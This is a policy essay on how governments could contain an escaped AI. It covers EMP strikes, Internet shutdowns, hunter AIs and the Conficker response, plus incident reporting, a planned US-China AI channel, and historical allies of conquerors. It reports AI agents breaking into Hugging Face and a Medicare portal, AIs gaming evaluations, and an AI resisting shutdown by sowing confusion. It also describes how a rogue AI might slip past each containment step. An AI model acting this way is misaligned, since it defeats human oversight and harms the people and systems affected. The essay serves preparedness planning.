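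Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials already know it is about to cause a catastrophe. That knowledge makes their job easier, since real officials might spend days arguing about what they were facing. He also supposes that the AI might survive without human maintainers, which makes it harder to beat than one that still needs people to repair its data centres. He doesn't consider local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or efforts to deter or persuade the AI. He also sets aside missile strikes on power stations and computing sites because he thinks they would be difficult to carry out worldwide.

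### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. The United States could use such pulses to destroy the equipment the AI runs on. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions.

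Vermeer thinks the plan could work only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulses would do enough damage to the right equipment.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

The first assumption is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Vermeer accepts the second assumption for a short list of targets, such as one country's data centres, but thinks a worldwide attack would probably need hundreds of explosions.

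The first and third assumptions also conflict. The pulses might work better against power lines than against computers inside buildings. In that case, homes and water pumps could lose electricity while a data centre with its own generators kept running. If the AI recovered from backup copies, people would have wrecked the equipment they needed to fight it.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet. An unannounced attack would look like the start of a nuclear war, and Vermeer warns that even partner countries might respond with nuclear weapons. The United States could launch the weapons without anyone's permission, but it would need Russia and China not to retaliate while American explosions disabled their power grids. It would have to convince both governments, perhaps within hours, that the AI was real and that the attack was not aimed at them.

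Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, he thinks they would do better to cut the electricity.

### Why cutting the power is harder than it sounds

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither US federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough. They think officials would most want to do so when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, officials' realistic option would be to go to court.

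Cutting a data centre off from the grid might achieve little, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials might also struggle to find the right building. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Congress could remove much of the legal uncertainty without another country's help, but a US law would not apply to a data centre in Malaysia.

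In his second Toronto lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano gave a political reason to doubt that one state could stop a rogue AI. According to Gibbs, he expects an AI to respond to drastic government action by creating confusion. A shutdown requires people to carry it out, and a judge asked to sign the order or an engineer told to switch off a data centre might not know whether the danger came from the AI or the government.

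A government might hesitate to order a shutdown because it would lose its own AI. According to BetaKit, Christiano has pointed out that not using these systems is risky when other people, companies and countries are using them. A president who switched off America's data centres, for example, would have to worry that China's were still running.

The argument about confusion is speculative, since nobody has seen a capable system try this against a government. It is strongest where officials have to improvise. If a law already specified who could order a shutdown and on what evidence, fewer people would need persuading during the crisis. The AI could still try to corrupt the evidence, and a law that made shutdowns easy would also make mistaken ones more likely.

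### Shutting down the Internet

The aim of shutting down the Internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers three approaches.

| Approach | What the United States would need | How the AI might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large networks from directing traffic to each other | Control of nearly all the biggest network companies at once, most of them probably foreign | By finding routes through smaller or private networks |
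| Close the root name servers, the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators: nine in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | By using the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Access to over 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned cables | By using satellites, private links and connections within countries |

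The root name servers are the most practical target for the United States, which could come close to shutting them down alone because most of the operators are American and the rest are in allied countries. But people use names because numbers are hard to remember, and an AI could easily remember the numbers. Most lookups would also keep working for about a day, since other computers store copies of the directory. A shutdown would therefore cause people a great deal of trouble and might hardly affect the AI.

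Controlling the network companies would do more. Vermeer suggests that if the US government could make the American ones comply, it might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the Internet. That could protect the United States if every copy of the AI were abroad, but it would not affect copies already inside the country.

Vermeer says that physically disconnecting the entire Internet is impossible on any useful timescale. Even a partial disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. But traffic is concentrated, so disabling a minority of sites could slow the Internet considerably.

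Slowing internet connections might hinder the AI's spread more than the coordination among its copies. If the AI's model file is one terabyte, copying it takes a little over two hours at a billion bits a second and about nine days at ten million bits a second. A short message with instructions for existing copies would arrive almost at once at either speed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, estimates that shutting down an AI that had taken over the Internet would do tens of trillions of dollars of economic damage and might kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed. He was speaking at a public event and gave no calculation, so these are rough guesses. His main point, which doesn't depend on them, is that such an AI could hold people to ransom because they could not shut it down without hurting themselves.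 Local backups and manual controls would reduce the harm and so weaken the threat.

None of the three approaches would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. People would still have to hunt for the copies and organise the search without the Internet.

### AI tools that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer's third measure is to release software against the rogue AI. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

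Both types would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer thinks this ability would probably exist by then, since the rogue AI would have it too. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. Ideally they would contain an off-switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the AI might find and use it.

The hunter would have to be strong enough to beat the AI and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter might be too slow if it had to wait for human approval, but it might become a second rogue AI if it could act freely. Testing it beforehand would give limited reassurance. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

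The hunter could have a large advantage in computing power. A government could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had hacked. This advantage would be smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over a large company's data centres, as in Christiano's scenario.

The Welchia worm, which someone released in August 2003, is a crude precedent for a hunter AI. It deleted another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help. Welchia was far simpler than a hunter AI, but it caused this disruption without any aims of its own.

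Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though he calls them highly speculative. They would also affect other countries. An American tool would have to break into computers in Brazil or India to delete copies there, and those governments might treat that as an attack. He suggests using AI tools first, then restricting the Internet, with nuclear pulses as a last resort, though even this combination might fail.

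### How companies and registries contained Conficker

In 2009 an international group kept Conficker, a self-spreading program, largely under control. The worm infected Windows computers and linked them into a network that its unknown author could command. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response based on interviews with 15 members of the international group.

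The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft repaired the flaw it used. One research institute saw attempted infections rise overnight from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those addresses to send orders to a vast number of machines. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, which allowed defenders to register them first.

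The security firm FireEye led a smaller effort of this kind against a spam network called Srizbi in late 2008. The defence lasted about two weeks before FireEye ran short of money and the criminals regained control. Microsoft sought help against Conficker from the registries, the organisations that manage address endings such as .com and .biz. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates Internet names, waived its fees. The group's core members met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February 2009, and by the time they announced the group on 12 February, they had registered every address the worm would try for the next ten days. China's registry also agreed quickly to block addresses ending in .cn, although sharing data between China and the United States later caused conflict.

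The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, using the address endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to enlist those countries' registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the national registries in an emergency. A few replied that their countries' laws did not allow what ICANN asked, and one accused it of making threats, but the vast majority cooperated. On 1 April the group blocked all the addresses.

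The group had already made some damaging mistakes. In March, members failed to register two or three addresses in time, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to the new version. The group had to secure 250 addresses a day, or at least 11,000 between the start of February and the second lapse on 17 March, and it secured more than 99.9% of them. The new version could also pass instructions directly between infected computers. In April the author used this method to install fake antivirus software without needing the blocked addresses.

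The older versions stayed cut off, but the group could not remove them. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected. Somebody had to clean each machine, and many owners never installed updates or had counterfeit copies of Windows that were harder to update. Infected memory sticks could bring the worm back into a newly cleaned network. The group was late to organise cleaning and unsystematic in contacting Internet providers. There was also no business model for cleaning up the Internet as a whole. Some members called the cleanup a complete failure, while another thought it had never been achievable.

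Members were volunteers, and many worked nights and weekends. They decided by consensus, which kept competing companies together, but one member recalled that they "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group had already split into smaller teams. The US government helped little, and one member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

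ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* concludes that the security and domain-name communities can work together to contain a global threat, and calls trust critical. The record supports the claim about cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that the Conficker Working Group prevented a disaster, because its members were judging their own work and nobody knows what the worm's author intended. The Rendon Group notes that the worm's author didn't seem to have tried very hard.

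A rogue AI would be much harder to stop than Conficker because it could decide for itself what to do next. Conficker needed orders, so blocking them left it mostly idle. Its author took weeks to answer each defensive move, while an AI might take minutes. An AI could also join the defenders' mailing list under several names.

In one respect, though, the AI might be easier to contain than Conficker. Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer, but a highly capable AI would probably need powerful chips, which are in far fewer places. If governments had already registered those chips as part of a limit on compute, they would know where to start looking.

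### What one state could do alone

| Measure | Who could carry it out | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to a known data centre at home | One state, given legal authority and control of the backup power | Copies abroad or in unknown places |
| Cut the country's networks off from abroad | One state, if it can direct its network companies | Copies already inside the country |
| Block addresses or slow the Internet worldwide | Companies and governments in many countries | Copies already running |
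| Use nuclear pulses | One state could launch them, but other nuclear powers would have to hold back | Shielded computers and backup copies |
| Delete copies with a hunter AI that is both strong and obedient | Nobody yet | Unknown |
| Confirm that the last copy is gone | Nobody yet | Unknown |

The United States has more of these options than any other country, because nine of the twelve root operators and many of the largest data centres are there. A smaller state could at most protect its own territory. But no state, including the United States, could be confident of stopping a rogue AI that had spread to several countries.

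The gap in the last row of the table may be the most serious. Researchers had reverse-engineered Conficker's code and were receiving signals from infected machines every day, yet their estimates of the number still infected ranged from 5 to 13 million. A rogue AI would have reason to hide, so a government would find it even harder to know when it could safely reconnect its networks.

Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should plan together before a crisis. With that preparation, several governments could shut down the affected data centres on their own territory at the same time. This would do far less damage than a nuclear pulse or a worldwide Internet shutdown. Each government would need only domestic powers that it already had or could give itself. They would still have to hear about the danger early enough to act together.

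## Whether a warning would cross borders in time

Governments that had agreed to shut down data centres together would still need a credible warning that a rogue AI was loose. The early signs might look like an ordinary attack by a rival state. RAND studied how American officials might respond to such signs in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

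### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator chaired the meeting. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world.

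The second turn was set a week later. By then investigators had established that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Part for China |
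|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking Beijing to help lock down networks. If American ships had sailed in the first week and investigators then blamed a rogue AI, the mistake would be hard to reverse, because Washington would need help from a government it had just threatened. Waiting for better evidence was also uncomfortable, because players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action.

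The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame. The government could strengthen the cyberdefences of important infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps would give investigators more time without threatening another country. But the players doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because it would depend on companies to report what was happening on their networks, and some of the robots would have come from foreign manufacturers.

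In all four runs, players also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

The exercise provides little evidence about what China would do, because nobody played the Chinese government. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. Every group learned the true cause after a week, whereas real investigators might take longer or name the wrong culprit. Four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose confrontation. The finding that the responses are mutually exclusive is more reliable, because it follows from what each response involves.

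European officials had similar trouble in a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the exercise, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, to carry out cyberattacks. The officials had no rogue AI to identify, but they still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

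### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In the most serious AI incident of 2026, the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood.

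If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent several days wondering whether the United States had attacked it. Washington could not have given a true explanation, because OpenAI did not yet have one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

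The Australian government waited much longer to learn of another incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI noticed late or noticed early and said nothing. The first problem calls for better monitoring and the second for a legal duty to report.

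Australia is a close ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so mistrust between the two governments probably doesn't explain the delay. A hotline between them would not have helped while neither knew what had happened. The information has to get from a company to its own government before any diplomat can pass it on.

### Duties to report at home

In most cases, only the developer can see what its systems are doing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection relies on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and there may be nobody monitoring a model that people have downloaded and modified. Their RAND report advises governments to consider making companies report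 AI risks and incidents, and to give employees protected ways to disclose them. An employee could then raise the alarm if managers decided an incident was too minor to report.

The shortest existing reporting deadlines cover only some cases. California requires companies to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, but allows 15 days for other critical safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's file. Companies can take much longer to report near misses. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that a company may mention them only in four-weekly updates on an unresolved serious incident, or in a final report up to 60 days after resolving it.

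These delays would matter most with a system that copies itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one escaped copy would become 32 after five days and 32,768 after 15, unless the system ran short of chips. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers or suspects an incident. At the same rate, one copy would have become 512 in the nine days before OpenAI identified its agents.

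### Which incidents deserve an international warning

A government that received a report would then have to decide whether to warn others. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in AI companies' published safety frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale. At level 5, the highest, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, so if officials waited for an obvious crisis, the situation could reach level 5 before they sent a warning.

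Gomez and colleagues have designed a more detailed test for deciding when to involve other countries. Escalation, meaning a call for joint international action, can be justified if harm has already crossed a border, if containing the incident requires action abroad, or if permanent damage in one country would affect others. A less serious incident could lead to an alert to share information or request help. National authorities would handle other incidents.

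They tried the test on ten documented incidents and looked for weaknesses in existing laws. One weakness is that some rules apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and caused no known injuries, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued that the law did not require a report.

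Gomez and colleagues would not require confirmed harm in a few cases. An AI that had evaded its developer's control, the theft of a sufficiently dangerous model, or expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction would trigger escalation immediately. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident once OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July. The rule is sensible for a rogue AI, because containing one is easiest before it has hurt anyone.

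Another weakness is judging each incident separately. OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July. An official who had seen both reports might have suspected a wider fault in the company's controls, even if neither event alone had met the threshold. Gomez and colleagues therefore want rules that connect small incidents that share a cause. Companies would have to report in a common format, and regulators could compare incidents across companies.

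A low threshold would also produce false alarms. Suppose officials examined 1,000 suspicious events a year, two of which were real escapes. If they caught both but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, they would send about 22 warnings, 20 of them false. Foreign governments would soon stop shutting down data centres in response. They might keep reading the warnings if responding usually meant only checking their networks, so there is good reason to have an alert level below escalation.

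### Staff and secrets

Someone with permission to act would have to be available at any hour to answer the warning and understand it. Keeping three people on duty day and night would take only about 13 staff on 40-hour weeks. Finding people with the right knowledge would be harder, since the players in RAND's American exercises noted that most AI experts work for private companies. The staff would also need a way to confirm who had sent a message, because a rogue AI might forge warnings or tell one government that the other had caused the attack.

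A truthful warning could give away secrets. If the United States told China that an American model had escaped and could enter well-protected networks, it would reveal what American AI can do. Sending China the model's file would make copies easier to recognise, but would hand over technology that the United States wants to keep. Under a policy of mutual sabotage, a government might fear that its warning would provoke an attack.

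The first message would need to include only when the incident began, which networks were at risk, whether copies had spread, and what the sender was doing about it. Technical details could follow if the receiving country found signs of the same system. Companies would also report more readily if the information did not immediately become evidence against them. Gomez and colleagues point to civil aviation, where international rules separate accident investigations from questions of blame and liability.

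### The planned channel between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting created a way to report an AI accident.

US officials announced plans for an incident line shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments said afterwards that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.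 The Chinese foreign ministry's statement still called it AI.

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the plan again in a New York speech on 10 November. He wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly if one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, details of who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert were still missing from public statements (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

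A channel used only for warnings about a country's own models would have been of little use between 16 and 20 July, when the Hugging Face attack was public but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its agents. The victim's government should also be able to use the channel to ask whether the other country's companies recognise an attack. Asking would start the search for the culprit sooner and might delay retaliation.

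Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third meeting of the year. The next day, Trump said they had agreed that they would create some joint safety mechanisms, TVN24 reports in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. His use of the future tense suggests that the incident channel was not yet operating, and neither government appears to have announced an opening date. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

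Washington and Beijing have yet to settle what the new channel is for. Technology does not explain the delay, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create their hotline in June 1963 and sent the first message on it that August. The two governments' positions leave room for a modest arrangement. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety at the same summit where Trump rejected global regulation, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and an incident channel would not regulate AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

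The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is broader and less specific. Bessent's version would be useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, because if a person has to approve a major attack, a warning has some chance of reaching that person first. But the understanding does not require either country to send a warning.

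A government might suspend even a working hotline during a political dispute. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but rarely used the line. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, separately from talks on AI.

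If a rogue AI struck during a crisis over Taiwan, officials would therefore be least willing to use the channel when they most needed it. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep the channel open during other disputes and by using it routinely. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so both sides at least knew that it worked and that someone was there.

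### Lessons from nuclear accidents and epidemics

Countries already have rules for warning each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Both sets are more specific than anything the United States and China had published about their AI channel by mid-November 2026.

| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Outbreaks of disease (2005) | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Two "yes" answers to four questions, or any case of four named diseases | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
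| Time allowed | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the assessment | "Prompt" |
| Who receives it | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The other government |
| Whether the sender must know the cause | No | No | Not stated |

Governments agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from the Soviet Union, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. A convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents opened for signature on 26 September and came into force a month later. It requires each country to name a contact who is always available. It also lets countries mark the information they share as confidential,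 which would be useful for warnings about AI.

The convention still relies on a country admitting that it has had an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may not have applied. Other countries could discover this release with their own instruments, but a rogue AI would leave no radioactive cloud to measure, so countries would depend more on honest reporting.

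The health rules handle uncertainty better. The four questions are whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments do not have to identify the cause before reporting. A similar rule for AI would let a country warn others about unexplained attacks on its power grid before investigators knew whether a rogue AI, criminals or a foreign state was responsible.

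Covid-19 tested the health rules. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unusual pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, although the rules allow only 24 hours for an initial response. Experts advising the WHO met on 22 and 23 January and were divided over whether to declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were 82 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China.

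An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 found that even then, many countries waited through February to see what would happen, losing weeks in which they could have slowed the virus. The warning they received did not commit them to act. An AI alert system would need to tie each level of warning to specific actions, such as searching networks at a low level and isolating suspect data centres at a higher one. Otherwise, ministers might spend their first meeting debating whether this was a crisis at all, the question that occupied the officials in the European exercises.

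Governments can also punish a country for being honest. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the omicron variant, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that had lost control of an AI system would know that other countries might cut its network connections or stop buying its companies' products. They might be right to cut the connections, but they could promise in advance to lift the restrictions once the danger had passed and to help with the repairs.

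The nuclear and health rules both use a central organisation, which becomes more useful as the number of countries grows. If 20 countries with large data centres all set up direct lines to one another, they would need 190 lines, compared with 20 to a shared office. A line between Washington and Beijing would not warn Malaysia or Brazil unless someone passed the message on. The Paris declaration's signatories support rapid alert systems but have not created one. Chatham House suggests that existing organisations could prepare without a new treaty. The UN's office for digital and emerging technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Neither step would oblige the United States or China to report an escaped system, but either country could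 use such an office to warn governments that the line between them doesn't reach.

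## Whether some would exploit the chaos

A government that learns of a rogue AI abroad could help to contain it. It could also offer the AI chips and electricity in return for protection, or attack a distracted rival, as Japan did in the Second World War. Germany's victories in May 1940 left French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia poorly defended. "Don't miss the bus" was the Japanese catchphrase of the day (Schweller, 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*), and Japan dropped its neutral policy and joined the Axis.

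### Why groups side with a strong newcomer

Randall Schweller, a political scientist, objects to the common view that states bandwagon, or join the stronger side, mainly out of fear. Stephen Walt, a leading scholar of alliances, found that most of the seriously threatened states he studied balanced against the threat. Schweller replies that Walt's cases leave out states that bandwagon to gain something.

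Schweller compares how much a state would sacrifice to gain more with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. "Lions" would sacrifice a lot to defend what they have but little to add to it. "Wolves" take great risks for unlimited gains. "Jackals" follow a wolf for a share of the gains, as Italy followed Germany. "Lambs" would sacrifice little for either, and some of them side with a strong power because another danger is more pressing, as Romania did when it joined the Axis for protection from the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria.

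A group that fears its neighbour more than a newcomer can gain by giving the newcomer soldiers, food and local knowledge. But once the neighbour has lost, the newcomer no longer needs the group, and the group has nobody else to turn to. Venice helped Louis XII of France enter Italy in return for land in Lombardy. Machiavelli wrote that the Venetians had made Louis ruler of two-thirds of Italy to gain a few cities. In 1508 France joined Spain and Austria to divide up Venice's territory.

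Some conquerors turn on their partners too soon. Napoleon attacked states that were willing to side with him, and Schweller thinks the coalition that defeated him would never have formed otherwise. Hitler made the same mistake when he attacked the Soviet Union. An AI adversary that kept its bargains until it no longer needed them would give its partners less warning of a betrayal.

### Tlaxcala's war against the Aztecs

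Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts). The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that, contrary to the popular story, these men could not have overthrown the Aztec empire without Native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who supplied tens of thousands of warriors.

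Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces surrounded by Aztec territory. Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* describes a 1517 war in which a blockade cut off Tlaxcala's salt and starved many of its people. The Tlaxcalans still fought the Spaniards at first, and the historian Ross Hassig thinks they were winning. According to the account in his *Xicotencatl*, they killed more than 45 Spaniards and left Cortés with about 250, some of them unfit to fight.

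But Tlaxcala was also losing many men, and its rulers had seen what Spanish guns, crossbows and cavalry could do. Armies in central Mexico rarely broke through each other's lines, because both sides had the same weapons. A few hundred Spaniards could open a gap for a large Tlaxcalan army to attack through. In September 1519 the rulers made peace and gained an ally against the Aztecs.

Politics at home influenced the decision. Maxixcatl, who ruled one of the two strongest provinces, favoured the alliance. Xicotencatl the Younger, the commanding general and heir to the other, wanted to keep fighting, and a victory would have raised his standing. Hassig suspects that each would have opposed whatever policy the other chose.

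The Tlaxcalans soon made use of their new Spanish allies. In October the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs, and installed a new ruler. Spanish writers said they had discovered an Aztec plot. Hassig finds no good evidence of one and thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the attack, which tested the Spaniards' loyalty and won Cholula back as an ally.

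Tlaxcala's bargaining power was greatest in 1520, after the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. By the time he got back to Tlaxcala, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* recounts the survivors' complaints that they had to pay for food and water with the gold they had carried out. Tlaxcala could have destroyed the remaining Spanish force. Instead, its rulers renewed the alliance in exchange for greater concessions, including lordship over three cities.

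The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete doubts that Cortés commanded the coalition that returned to Tenochtitlan. In *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021), he writes that Cortés wanted to attack the city directly, but his allies persuaded or forced him to begin with long campaigns against the cities that paid the Aztecs tribute. These campaigns let the allies put friendly rulers in power there. Defeating the Aztecs was almost the only aim that all the coalition's members shared.

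| Group | What it hoped to get from the war, in Navarrete's account |
|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Victory in a long and bloody rivalry |
| Texcoco | More power, at the expense of its former partners |
| Chalco | Freedom, 50 years after the Aztecs conquered it |
| Huexotzinco | Freedom, about ten years after the Aztecs conquered it |
| Otomí people and people without land | Perhaps a social revolution |

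Smallpox reached Mexico with another Spanish expedition in 1520 and was raging in Tenochtitlan by the autumn. It killed the new Aztec king, Cuitlahuac, and also Maxixcatl, whose heir was only 12 or 13. When the final siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. The city fell in August.

Cortés needed Tlaxcala less by then. Texcoco had given him troops and a base near the capital, and Tlaxcalan workers had already cut the timber for his ships. Shortly before the siege, Cortés hanged Xicotencatl, officially for desertion. Hassig doubts this, because Cortés did not punish other allies who left during the war. He thinks Cortés wanted to remove a possible opponent who had become more powerful since Maxixcatl's death, and waited until it was safe.

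### What the allies received

The allies had reason to expect a different outcome. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed the losers and left them to run their own affairs. Navarrete thinks the allies planned for a negotiated surrender that would replace the Aztec leaders and spare most of the population. But Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec ruler, killed rivals at home and suppressed those who favoured a settlement. The siege destroyed the city, and Spain then ruled Mexico much more directly than any earlier empire had.

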